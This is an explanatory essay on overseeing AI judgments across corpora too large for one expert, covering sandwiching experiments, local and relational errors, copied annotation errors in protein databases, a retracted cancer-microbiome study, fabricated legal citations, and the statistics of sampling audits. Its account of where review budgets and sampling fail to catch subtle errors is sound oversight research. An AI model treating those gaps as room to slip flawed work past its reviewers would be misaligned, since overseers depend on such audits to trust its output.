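# Overseeing AI judgments in domains too large for any single human expert

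## Why no single expert can check a whole legal code, genome or codebase

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can read a very large body of connected material, called a corpus, and judge every item in it. For example, they can judge whether each provision of a legal code creates a crime, whether each variant in a genome causes disease, or whether each function in a codebase works. These judgments need to be checked, but no one person can check them all. A specialist may well understand a given item better than the model does, but each specialist knows only a small part of the corpus. Overseers therefore rely on methods such as random samples, panels of specialists, automatic tests and other AI models, each of which misses some kinds of error.

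Lawyers faced this problem long before AI. In 1982, the US Department of Justice set out to count the federal crimes. Rahman (2013), writing for the Library of Congress in *Frequent Reference Question*, says the department wanted the number for a campaign to get Congress to revise the criminal law, which was then scattered over 50 titles and 23,000 pages. Baker (2014) testified that the department's lawyers went through every page of the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, by hand. After two years, they had only an estimate of about 3,000. Ronald Gainer, the official in charge, later said that even several lifetimes might not be enough to find the answer.

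Most of the provisions were not hard to assess individually, since a competent prosecutor can usually tell whether a given paragraph creates a crime. But over two-thirds of the provisions that create crimes are outside Title 18, the federal criminal code (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026, *Code Rot*), so the lawyers could not confine themselves to the part they knew. It is also unclear what to count, because one statute often contains several crimes. The Heritage Foundation's *Revisiting the Explosive Growth of Federal Crimes* treats the number in each statute as a matter of judgment. A later computer count by the Heritage Foundation (2022) found 5,199 crimes as of 2019, but its algorithm could not precisely separate the crimes within a section.

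Congress is still trying to get a count of federal crimes. In December 2025, the House passed a bill that would require the Justice Department to list every statutory crime, with its penalties, the state of mind it requires and fifteen years of prosecution figures. A Senate committee approved a similar version the next spring. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 2159, Count the Crimes to Cut Act* (2026), expected the work to require 35 attorneys and cost $7 million.

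### How long the reading would take

The US Code has approximately 33 million words, according to *What Is the Law?* by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of DNA. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had around 40 million lines of code by 2025. The table shows how long one person would need to read each at a fairly brisk pace, working 2,000 hours a year.

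| Corpus | Size | Assumed pace | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Code | 33 million words | 250 words a minute | 1.1 working years |
| Human genome | 3.1 billion letters | 10 letters a second | 43 working years |
| Linux kernel | 40 million lines | 400 lines an hour | 50 working years |

A year of reading the Code at the speed of a novel would produce no judgments about it. The 35 attorneys give a better idea of the work. The Congressional Budget Office allows $185,000 a year for each attorney, so $7 million pays for roughly one year of all 35, or 70,000 hours. *Properties of the United States Code Citation Network* (2009) counted 59,988 sections in the Code, which would allow 70 minutes for each. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) counted structural elements of every size and found 838,800 in 2019, which would allow five minutes for each, including the time spent looking up prosecutions.

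Estimates of the US Code's size depend on what is counted. Mantzaris and Fošner (2025), in *US Code growth 1991-2025*, counted only effective and permanent law and found 24.4 million words. That count grew in 30 of 33 years, so anyone who spent a year reading the Code would finish with an out-of-date edition. Federal regulations, which are separate from the Code, totaled another 84.3 million tokens (words and similar units of text) in 2019.

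The genome figure is misleading for a different reason. Geneticists look at variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence, rather than at every letter. A typical person has four to five million variants, and at five minutes each, four million would take 167 working years. Laboratories use software to discard nearly all of them before anyone looks, which is sensible but leaves several million judgments that no person has checked.

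### Breadth and depth

An AI that knows more than its overseers raises two separate worries, depth and breadth. The problem is depth when the model understands a single item so much better than any living expert that the best people in the field, given a year, still could not tell whether it was right. The problem is breadth when some specialist could check any given item in an afternoon, but there are too many items to check them all, and nobody can hold all the connections between them in mind. Legal codes, genomes and codebases mainly pose the problem of breadth, even when the model is a worse lawyer, geneticist or programmer than every specialist.

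Researchers use the term scalable oversight for both. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. That definition mainly concerns depth. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is more concerned with the time that checking takes, and gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. A user could judge the work well by inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has those hours for every training example, so the trainers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behavior as separate challenges.

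Quantity and cost are arguably the more pressing problem in practice. Suppose an AI agent fixes bugs in a codebase. A reviewer with enough time could read each change, the tests and the agent's whole working record, and tell whether the change is good or introduces a vulnerability. But the agent submits thousands of changes, so whoever runs the project has to decide how much labor each one gets, and that budget determines how subtle a flaw the review can catch. Better oversight then means catching more flaws for the same money. But some actions are so subtle that checking a single one would use up the entire project's budget, and for those it makes no difference whether the check is unaffordable or impossible.

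A single expert can reach the limit of what they can check early in a corpus, because its parts are connected. Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025), in *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code*, found that Title 15, on commerce and trade, frequently refers to the titles on taxation and agriculture. Checking a trade provision may therefore require a trade lawyer, a tax lawyer and someone who knows farm policy, plus time for them to confer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, expect future models to solve problems that span too many disciplines for any one person to verify in full, since even the best experts know only one narrow area.

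*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that software reviewers stop judging every change and instead judge the decisions and contracts that each change must satisfy, which are short, stable and far fewer. This may well suit a codebase, but Congress supplies no such contract for testing a reading of its statutes, and there is none for a genome either.

### Sandwiching

Much of the early experimental work on scalable oversight used a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues first tested. The model's ability falls between that of non-experts, who cannot do the task reliably by themselves, and experts, who can. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written, and the experts grade the result at the end. The purpose is to practice,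 while experts can still grade the model, for a future in which nobody can.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with two groups of five people. Each group answered 100 multiple-choice questions and could question an unreliable chat assistant freely. One group answered specialized exam questions, and the other answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read a whole story. In each group, one person working unaided did far better than the other four and also outperformed the model. The researchers excluded these two people from the results because the design requires participants who lack something the model can supply. With the assistant's help, the remaining participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

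The story task is a small version of the breadth problem. Any of the participants could have answered from the text in 15 to 30 minutes, but the time limit didn't give them that long. However, someone had already read every story and written down the right answers. Both sets of questions came with an answer key, so the researchers didn't need experts at all.

No answer key exists for a whole corpus, and no one can write one. Specialists could each supply answers for their own part, at the cost worked out above, but questions that span several parts would remain unanswered. Existing lists are a poor substitute because they can be incomplete. San Francisco's City Attorney published a list of 132 city commissions and similar bodies in 2022, and two years later a civil grand jury found more. When Surani and colleagues tested STARA, their AI system for searching legal codes, they had to measure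 it against three human compilations they knew were incomplete.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures a method by the gap between what a model does under non-expert and expert supervision. The early optimism has held up less well. In the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), aids for human judges did not improve overall accuracy compared with just letting the judges consult a capable model, although the aids were simple and every question had only two possible answers.

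### Local and relational errors

Enough specialists, each checking a share of a corpus, would eventually find its local errors, meaning wrong judgments that a reader can spot from the item and its immediate context. They could still miss relational errors, which show only when someone considers two or more items together. The missing answer key would matter less if the items were unrelated, because the specialists would then eventually find every error.

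In law, a model makes a local error if it reports that a provision creates a crime when the provision sets only a civil fine. Anyone who reads the provision can see the mistake. Chapter 24 of San Francisco's Administrative Code establishes a redevelopment agency, but California abolished all such agencies in 2012, as Ho and colleagues recount, and the city never removed the chapter. A model that listed the agency among the city's public bodies would be wrong even though it had read the chapter correctly, and a reviewer would have to check state law as well to find the error.

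A model reading a genome makes a local error if it marks a variant as harmless when the variant cuts an essential protein short. A relational error can occur with a disease that appears only when both of a person's copies of a gene fail. Suppose the model finds two damaging variants in such a gene and reports each as "carrier only, no effect on health". Each report would be right if the other variant were absent. But if the two variants lie on different copies, the person has no working copy and both reports are wrong.

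In software, approving a function that reads one element past the end of a list would be a local error. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of an error that spanned two programs. One produced figures in pound-force seconds, and the other took them for newton-seconds. A reviewer who read only one of the programs could easily have missed the error.

Both kinds of error become unmanageable as the corpus grows, though at different speeds. A model that is right about 98% of items still makes 20,000 errors on a million items. In a spot check, the same share of the criminal statutes STARA reported proved genuine. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, previewed a plan to have an AI tool scan some 200,000 federal rules. At the same error rate, the tool would make about 4,000 mistakes.

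Local errors grow in proportion to the number of items, but the number of pairs that could conflict grows roughly with its square, because *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A legal code of 100,000 provisions has about 5 billion pairs. At one second per pair, one person would need 694 working years to check them all, and checking for conflicts among three provisions would take even longer.

Most pairs of sections are unrelated, so a reviewer could save time by following the cross-references. *Measuring Law Over Time* found 112,100 of these in the US Code in 2019. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person a little over nine working years, which a team could manage. *Properties of the United States Code Citation Network* also found that citations join 34,674 sections into a single network. But following cross-references would miss any connection that nobody wrote down. For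 example, New York's Education Law still directs the state's Board of Regents to report on disciplinary action against "subversive" teachers, almost sixty years after the Supreme Court struck down the scheme behind it. Ho and colleagues observe that such rulings generally leave a code's text unchanged, and readers have to find out about them for themselves.

### What an overseer can ask

Since nobody can check everything, an overseer has to decide what to find out. One question is how often the model is wrong. If the error rate is 2%, a legislature can judge roughly how far to trust the model's list as a whole, but not which entries to remove.

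A reviewer can confirm that every crime on a model's list is genuine and still learn nothing about any crimes the model missed.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that limited expert oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may still let through rare failures that do significant damage. An error rate doesn't show whether any single error is disastrous, because errors differ so much in the harm they do. Ho and colleagues cite an AI tool that the Department of Government Efficiency built to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Most of those mistakes may have done no harm, but by June 2025 the tool's output had led officials to cancel at least two dozen contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing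 device for research on cancer treatments.

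## How one error spreads through a large collection

An error also does more harm when other entries depend on it. Protein databases are a well-documented example because biologists have added to them for decades and have counted the mistakes several times. An entry gives a protein's sequence (the order of its building blocks, called amino acids) and an annotation (a short note on what the protein does). Laboratory tests of a protein's function are slow. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimates of the share of proteins with any experimental data in UniProtKB, the most widely used of these databases, range from under 0.5% to 15%. Software annotates most of the rest, usually by copying the annotation of a similar protein.

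Suppose a biologist misreads an experiment and records the wrong function for protein A. Later, someone sequences a new genome, and annotation software finds that protein B resembles A and copies A's annotation. Protein C resembles B more than it resembles A, so the software copies B's annotation to C. A researcher who then looks up A finds two similar proteins with the same function and takes them as confirmation, although both annotations came from A. If ten entries each have a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten will be wrong about once in 10 trillion cases if they are independent, but once in 20 if they are copies of a single entry.

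Eventually somebody repeats the experiment and corrects A. But B and C stay wrong, because nobody knows they came from A. The entry for A was a root error, the first wrong entry from which the others followed. The database lacks provenance, a record of where each entry came from and what it was based on.

### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose each copying step has a 5% chance of adding an error to an entry, and no step repairs errors. After one step, 95% of entries are right, and after two steps, about 90% are (0.95 × 0.95). After ten steps, about 60% are right (0.95^10) and about 40% are wrong.

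Real databases contain chains of many lengths. A slightly fuller model starts with a core of tested entries that are all right. Each new entry then copies a randomly chosen existing one, again with a 5% chance of a new error. If a share *c* of the *n* entries is right, the next entry is right with probability 0.95*c*, which lowers the share by about 0.05*c*/*n*. Once the database has grown to *k* times the size of its core, the share of right entries is about *k*^−0.05, so it falls as the database grows even if the software never becomes less reliable. About 9% of all entries are wrong if the tested core makes up 15% of the database, and about 23% are wrong if it makes up only 0.5%.

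In 2002, Gilks, Audit and three colleagues developed a probabilistic theory of how copying spreads errors through protein databases, a process they called percolation. They later extended the theory to databases with a hierarchical structure. Such models show that copying can seriously degrade a database if it has enough errors to begin with. *Clustering the annotation space of proteins* (Kunin and Ouzounis, 2005) cites an analysis suggesting that errors may spread exponentially as databases grow, until whole families of proteins have the wrong annotation.

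The error rate per step is probably higher than 5%. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) added errors to a database at known rates, measured how much worse its predictions became, and used the results to estimate how many errors it already contained. They put the error rate at 49% for annotations that curators had made from sequence similarity, and at 13% to 18% for the others. Many proteins also lack a close relative with a known function. In *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes*, only 28% of a random sample of 2,000 bacterial proteins were at least 40% identical to an experimentally studied protein. Even at 40% identity, a copied annotation is often wrong.

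A spelling mistake can show that one entry was copied from another, which is usually hard to prove. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries with the description "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative" that software had evidently copied from entry to entry. The typo was harmless, but they also traced a more serious error to a fungal entry from May 2010, which joined two unrelated proteins into one, probably because of a genome assembly error. By April 2014, four entries for one of those proteins in other fungi had the other protein's name.

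### The 37 enzyme families

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how many errors had built up in the entries for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. To have known answers to check against, they chose 37 enzyme families whose functions biologists had already worked out in detail, in nearly all cases along with the three-dimensional structure. The families belonged to six superfamilies, larger groups of related enzymes that share some of their chemistry but carry out different reactions.

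The researchers collected 7,255 sequences annotated with one of the 37 functions in any of four databases. Experts write the entries in Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProtKB. Software produces most of the annotations in GenBank NR and in TrEMBL, the unreviewed part of UniProtKB. The fourth, KEGG, covers metabolic pathways and probably takes some of its annotations from the others.

Each sequence had to pass four tests in turn. It had to match the patterns typical of the superfamily, then the narrower patterns typical of the family, and then contain the amino acids required for the reaction. The researchers then compared it with a statistical model that experts had built from known members, and it had to score above a threshold set separately for each family. A sequence that failed any test counted as an error.

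In the three databases that relied mainly on software, the average error rate for a superfamily ranged from 5% to 63%. Ten of the 37 families had error rates above 80% in at least one database. In Swiss-Prot, the rate was close to 0% for most families but quite high for a few. In GenBank NR, 85% of the errors were annotations more specific than the evidence supported. They typically named a particular reaction when there was only enough evidence to place the sequence in the superfamily, or when the sequence fitted a similar family better.

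The tests seem to have been reliable. The researchers searched the literature for experiments on 1,155 sequences they had marked as wrong and found only six that contradicted their judgment. Other laboratories later studied 27 of the sequences, and the tests had classified 26 correctly. However, the 37 families are probably harder to annotate than most proteins, because a close relative may carry out a different reaction, so the results don't give an error rate for the databases as a whole.

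Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the GenBank NR sequences by submission year. Almost none of the 1993 submissions were wrongly annotated, but about 40% of the 2005 submissions were. Annotation methods had improved over those years, so the researchers suspected that errors were being copied. When they drew a network of similar sequences year by year, a single protein with an early wrong annotation often gained neighbors with the same wrong annotation. For example, one sequence labeled "mandelate racemase" almost certainly had a different function, and 11 near-identical sequences had the same label. This pattern suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because GenBank NR kept too little provenance to trace where the annotations came from.

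When the researchers rechecked a random 111 of the 1,112 wrong entries they had found in GenBank NR, 96% still had the same annotation. Three had been corrected, and one had had its annotation removed. GenBank NR is partly an archive of what scientists submitted, so its staff usually can't correct a submitter's annotation. Even a submitter who corrected an annotation would have had no list of the entries that relied on the old version.

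### The databases in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found similar problems. Rembeza and Engqvist tested 122 representative proteins from a single class of enzymes in BRENDA, an enzyme database, and concluded that at least 78% of the class had the wrong annotation. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN*, which recounts their work, adds that the share of wrong annotations had risen over time.

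Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, looked at ten bacterial genomes whose automatic annotations curators had checked against published experiments. The curators had meaningfully changed the recorded function of about 13% of the proteins in each genome, ranging from 5% to 23%. Not all of these changes corrected errors, since some filled a blank or made a vague description more precise. But the curators could correct annotations only for proteins with published experiments, so other errors probably remain.

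UniProtKB grew enormously and then shrank. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, counted about 246 million entries. They also describe how the database now copies annotations by rule, using a program that sorts proteins into families and checks a set of conditions before each transfer. This is more careful than copying from the nearest match, and it makes repairs easier because a curator can correct a bad rule and run it again. One update added 9,141 rules and almost 120 million predictions.

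UniProt's staff have since moved a large part of the collection into an archive. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, found that 125.9 million entries were archived in 2025. Another 58.9 million were due to follow in 2026, which would leave 141.2 million, including all of Swiss-Prot. But the staff wanted to remove near-duplicates and chose mainly by how well each genome represents its species, so a wrong annotation in a representative genome stays in the collection.

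### Human DNA mistaken for bacteria

Errors in a reference collection can do more damage outside it, among people who use it without knowing its faults. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that tumors contain distinctive mixtures of microbes. They had searched 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from human cancers, and found a microbial signature for 32 of 33 types of cancer. Most of their classifiers, which identified a cancer from its microbes, were 95% to 100% accurate. Some seemed to work on blood samples too, which suggested a new way to diagnose cancer.

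Some of the signatures included microbes known only from the ocean, from plants or from extreme environments. This made Gihawi, Ge and colleagues suspicious, and they went back to the raw data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023). A tumor sample is almost entirely human DNA, so Poore and colleagues had set aside the fragments that matched the human genome and compared the rest with a database of microbial genomes. But in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues examined, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human fragments per sample remained. The microbial database didn't contain the human genome, so the comparison couldn't identify these fragments as human. It did contain many unfinished bacterial genomes, and thousands of such genomes in public databases accidentally include stretches of human DNA. The human fragments matched those stretches, and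 the software counted them as bacteria.

In 156 bladder cancer samples, the original analysis had found an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus*, a common bacterium. Gihawi and colleagues found 36. They also compared fragments from one tumor with a database that contained only *Streptococcus* genomes. About 1.4 million pairs of fragments matched, but 98% of the matching fragments were human. When the researchers added the human genome to the database, the number of matching pairs fell to about 11,000.

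Gihawi and colleagues found a separate error in a processing step meant to remove differences between laboratories. One virus had a count of zero in every adrenal cancer sample, yet after processing, 71 of the 79 tumors had exactly the same value, which set them apart from nearly all the other samples. To measure the effect, the researchers trained classifiers on processed data for which every original count was zero. The classifiers should have learned nothing, but the typical one recognized 94% of the samples of its cancer and correctly rejected 90% of the others.

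By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the data. One predicted the survival of breast cancer patients from a set of microbes that included *Methanothermus*, which lives in hydrothermal vents on the sea floor. Each study had its own question and statistics, so together they could easily have looked like a body of evidence.

The original team, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* that the processing step had never been given the cancer type. When they trained classifiers on data from one sequencing center at a time, the raw and processed versions worked equally well. They found human DNA in only about 1% of the genomes in their databases, and pointed out that their critics had never examined those databases. They said the critics had detected extra human fragments by using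 a human reference genome that did not exist in 2020. Finally, they repeated the whole analysis with cleaned databases, and again with their critics' method, and still found differences between cancers.

The 1% figure is still a concern because it would mean about 600 of the 59,963 genomes in the larger database. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that even one stretch of human DNA can produce a huge false count if its sequence is repeated many times in the human genome. The match between raw and processed data is a better argument, but it supports only the processing, because both versions were wrong if most of the raw counts were human DNA.

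Ge and colleagues then analyzed 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer. Half of the original counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. They found a virus already known to cause cervical cancer in most of the cervical tumors, so their method could detect real microbes, but they saw no evidence of a community of microbes in any type of cancer. *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in July 2024. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* (Pourbahrighesmat, Tojjari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study that built on the 2020 paper was retracted in 2025. The review still relies on bacteria found in stool, where results have agreed across several groups of patients, but is cautious about faint signals from inside tumors.

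A later study of fungi in tumors had the same problem. It reported 54,641 fragments of the skin fungus *Malassezia globosa* in one blood sample, where Ge and colleagues found four. Nearly all the extra fragments matched two pieces of human DNA in the fungus's reference genome. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which maintains GenBank, removed both pieces in December 2023, but this did not change the counts already published.

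### An invented precedent and a copied flaw

Legal citations are a form of provenance that should stop such chains, because anyone can look up the earlier cases a judge relies on, but they work only if somebody checks them. In Georgia, Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to reopen her divorce case on the ground that her husband had not notified her properly. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, which the husband's lawyer had cited when opposing the request (Freed, 2025, *Georgia court confronts lawyers' apparent use of AI*). The lawyer had apparently drafted the order as well, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes as common practice in many state courts.

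Shahid appealed and pointed out that the cases were fictitious. The lawyer responded by repeating them and adding more, according to Slashdot's *Georgia Court Throws Out Earlier Ruling That Relied on Fake Cases*. According to Legal AI Governance's case summary, *Shahid v. Esaam*, 11 of the 15 citations were invented. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer. The judges thought generative AI had probably produced the citations.

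Here the error had spread only one step, from a lawyer's filing to a judge's order, but a later lawyer could have cited that order, which was real. The same thing has since happened in Georgia's courts. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that a trial court used a prosecutor's brief that cited non-existent cases when it denied a convicted murderer a new trial. The state's Supreme Court threw out that order and suspended the prosecutor from practicing before it for six months. A month later, the Court of Appeals dealt with another order that a party's lawyer had drafted, this time in a case against a school district (Berman, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, 2026).

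Programmers copy code much as biologists copy annotations. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali and colleagues (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for one faulty way of writing a small web server. The server takes the file name from a visitor's request and adds it to the address of a public folder. It doesn't check for "../", which means "go up one folder", so a visitor can read private files outside that folder. The researchers found the flaw in 1,756 projects and reported it to their maintainers, but only 14% of the reports led to a fix.

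Each project had its own copy of the code, so each needed its own repair. If the projects had loaded the code from a shared library, they would have listed that library by name, and most could have got the fix by updating it. The researchers also found that several popular AI models wrote the same flaw into new code, probably because their training data contained so many copies of it.

### Tracing an error to its root

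When the sources are on record, one correction can repair several entries. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* gives an example. A program that sorted enzymes into classes assigned a protein called P94598 to a different class than Swiss-Prot did, with a probability of 1. The researchers found that the program was relying on a similar protein, P95544. They read the publication behind the entry for P95544 and found that the database had that protein in the wrong class. Once they corrected it, the program also classified P94598 correctly, although nobody had changed the entry for P94598.

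Schnoes and colleagues recommended evidence codes, which are standard labels for the kind of evidence supporting an annotation. One code marks functions tested directly in a laboratory, so a user can search for those entries and ignore the rest. This takes little effort, but a code for "inferred from similarity" doesn't necessarily identify the entry that the annotation came from, so the codes are better for avoiding copied annotations than for repairing them.

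Provenance is also easy to lose when information moves from one collection to another. Schnoes and colleagues found proteins annotated "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which looks like the name of an enzyme that carries out two reactions. No such enzyme exists in that superfamily. The phrase named a structural region that many different enzymes share, and somebody had copied it without saying so.

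A recent example comes from GenePT, a method that turns written summaries of genes into numbers that a model can use. For genes that few people have studied, the most informative sentences in these summaries may come from an automatic annotation program. *When gene summaries reveal the answers* (2026) reports that the text released with GenePT includes those sentences without the tags that showed their source. If researchers then test whether a model can predict the same annotations, the answers may already be in its input. Removing these sentences made the largest difference for genes with ten or fewer publications, although the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Contradictions in Wikipedia reach test datasets in much the same way.

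### When one model judges every item

Copied errors take time to build up, and the ones that Schnoes and colleagues counted had accumulated over twelve years. A single AI model that judges every item can produce the same pattern in one run without copying anything. If it treats every fine as a criminal penalty, it will report civil offenses as crimes in one title of the US Code after another. These errors all come from the same misunderstanding in the model.

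De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found errors of this kind when they checked DeepECTransformer, a model that predicts an enzyme's function from its sequence. The model had assigned functions to 453 *E. coli* proteins whose functions biologists had listed as unknown. They reviewed each prediction and judged 166 correct, although all but three of those were already known or less precise than the existing annotation. Another 245, or 54%, conflicted with the evidence, and the researchers could not settle the remaining 42.

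Of the 245 conflicting predictions, 126 repeated a function that the model had also given to other proteins. For example, it identified 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor. None of the 12 resembled a histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that eight of them had other functions. A reader who saw 12 matching entries might well have found them convincing. The researchers suspect that the model defaults to functions that are frequent in its training data when it can't tell proteins apart. These were hard cases, so the error rate would be lower on ordinary proteins.

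Provenance is less helpful against such errors. Every entry comes from the same model, so tracing an entry to its source doesn't reveal the misunderstanding. The errors may also look like good work. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) found that when a language model trained to describe proteins made mistakes, it most often gave a confident, well-formed description of the wrong protein family. A second model may not catch these errors, since different models can make the same mistake. However, they may be much easier to fix than copied errors. Once someone has identified the misunderstanding, they can correct the model or its instructions and rerun it on the whole corpus, without having to persuade thousands of submitters.

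Both kinds of error can occur together. Bateman and colleagues report that ProtNLM, a language model from Google, has named more than 28 million proteins that UniProtKB had listed as uncharacterized. They consider the model accurate, but even a 2% error rate would give more than 560,000 entries the wrong name, and other software could copy those names to new proteins or be trained on them.

Errors already in a database can also distort tests of a new model. *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching* (2026) describes an AI system that annotated all of Swiss-Prot, and reports that it was as consistent as an expert curator. The test excluded each protein from its own search results so that the system could not look up the answer, but it did not exclude the protein's relatives. If a curator once copied a wrong annotation from a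 relative, the system could make the same mistake and the test would count it as a success. That should be rare in Swiss-Prot, where Schnoes and colleagues found few errors, but a similar test on TrEMBL would be much harder to trust.

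## Checking a random sample

Experts can avoid repeating old mistakes by judging some items from scratch. In a sampling audit, they review a random sample of judgments and use the share that are wrong to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose a model has judged whether each of the 100,000 provisions in a legal code creates a crime. At half an hour per provision, a full review would take one person 25 working years. The legislature can pay for 400 reviews, or 200 hours of work.

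The auditors use a computer to pick 400 provisions at random, so every provision has the same chance of selection. An expert reads each one and decides whether it creates a crime, preferably before seeing the model's answer. If the experts disagree with the model on 36 provisions, the estimated error rate is 9%, or about 9,000 errors in the whole code.

The estimate depends on choosing the provisions at random. If the auditors had picked the provisions they knew best, or the ones the model's developer suggested, they would have learned little about the others. They also need a new sample for each audit. Correcting the 36 errors leaves thousands of others in place, and if the developer adjusts the model until it gets these 400 provisions right, those provisions no longer represent the rest.

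The errors may also share a cause. If 20 of the 36 come from treating a civil fine as a criminal penalty, the AI has probably made the same mistake on about 5,000 provisions in the code. After the developer tries to fix this, a second audit with new provisions will show whether the fix worked.

### How precise the estimate is

A different 400 provisions would have given a slightly different count. Auditors express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. If *p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of items, the usual 95% interval is approximately

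*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.09 and *n* = 400, the margin is 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 6.2% to 11.8%, or from 6,200 to 11,800 errors in the code. The 95% confidence level means that if the auditors repeated the procedure many times with new samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The size of the corpus hardly affects the margin of error. The same 400 reviews would give almost the same interval for a code of ten million provisions, which makes sampling one of the few methods that does not require more work as the corpus grows. But the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the auditors would need 1,600 reviews to halve it.

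The formula fails when the experts find no errors, because it then gives an interval of zero plus or minus zero. Auditors can use the rule of three instead. If *n* random items contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This bound is the error rate at which an error-free sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If the true rate is *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

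Suppose the experts had reviewed 300 provisions and found nothing wrong. The upper bound on the error rate would be 1%, so the code could still contain 1,000 errors. The experts would need 3,000 clean reviews to lower that to 100 errors. A few hundred clean reviews are good evidence that the model isn't wildly unreliable, but weak evidence that the list is safe to use without further checks.

### Sampling some items more heavily

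Auditors can often estimate the error rate more precisely with the same 400 reviews by dividing the corpus into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. Suppose the model marks its judgments on 10,000 provisions as unsure and those on the other 90,000 as confident. Its true error rate is 45% in the unsure group and 5% in the confident group, or 9% overall.

A simple random sample would include only about 40 unsure provisions, so the auditors would know the error rate in that group to within about ±15 percentage points. Reviewing 200 provisions from each group instead would reduce that margin to about ±7 points. The margin for the overall estimate would stay at ±2.8 points, though the estimate for the confident group would be slightly less precise.

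They must then weight each group's error rate by the group's size, which gives an overall rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45% = 9%. The 400 reviews would contain about 100 errors, so dividing errors by reviews without weighting would give 25%.

Auditors can use the same approach for high-stakes judgments. A wrong judgment about a provision that carries a prison sentence may do much more harm than one about a parking rule, so auditors can give the prison provisions ten times the usual chance of selection and count each one as a tenth of an item in the overall estimate. In software, they could use risk scores like those Meta gives to code changes to decide where to add reviews.

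Skipping the confident or low-stakes items altogether would be a mistake. A sample can't represent items that have no chance of selection, and models can be confidently wrong. In the example, the confident group contains 4,500 errors, as many as the unsure group.

### Sampling whole chapters

Experts usually prefer to review a whole chapter or file rather than scattered items, because once they have learned the definitions and background, each further provision takes less time. But the model's judgments about provisions in the same chapter tend to be right or wrong together. If the model misreads a definition at the start of a chapter, it may misjudge every provision that uses the term, and an expert learns little more from finding that mistake 20 times than from finding it once.

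Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of provisions reviewed in each chapter and *ρ* (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike they are. *ρ* is 0 when provisions in the same chapter are no more alike than provisions from different chapters, and 1 when every chapter is entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independently chosen provisions that would be equally informative.

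Suppose the auditors choose 20 chapters, review 20 provisions in each, and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so their 400 reviews give only about as much information as 83 independent reviews. The interval around 9% widens to roughly 3% to 15%. If they instead reviewed 20 provisions in each of 15 chapters, with the same *ρ*, and found no errors in the 300, the upper limit on the error rate from the rule of three would be nearly 5% rather than 1%.

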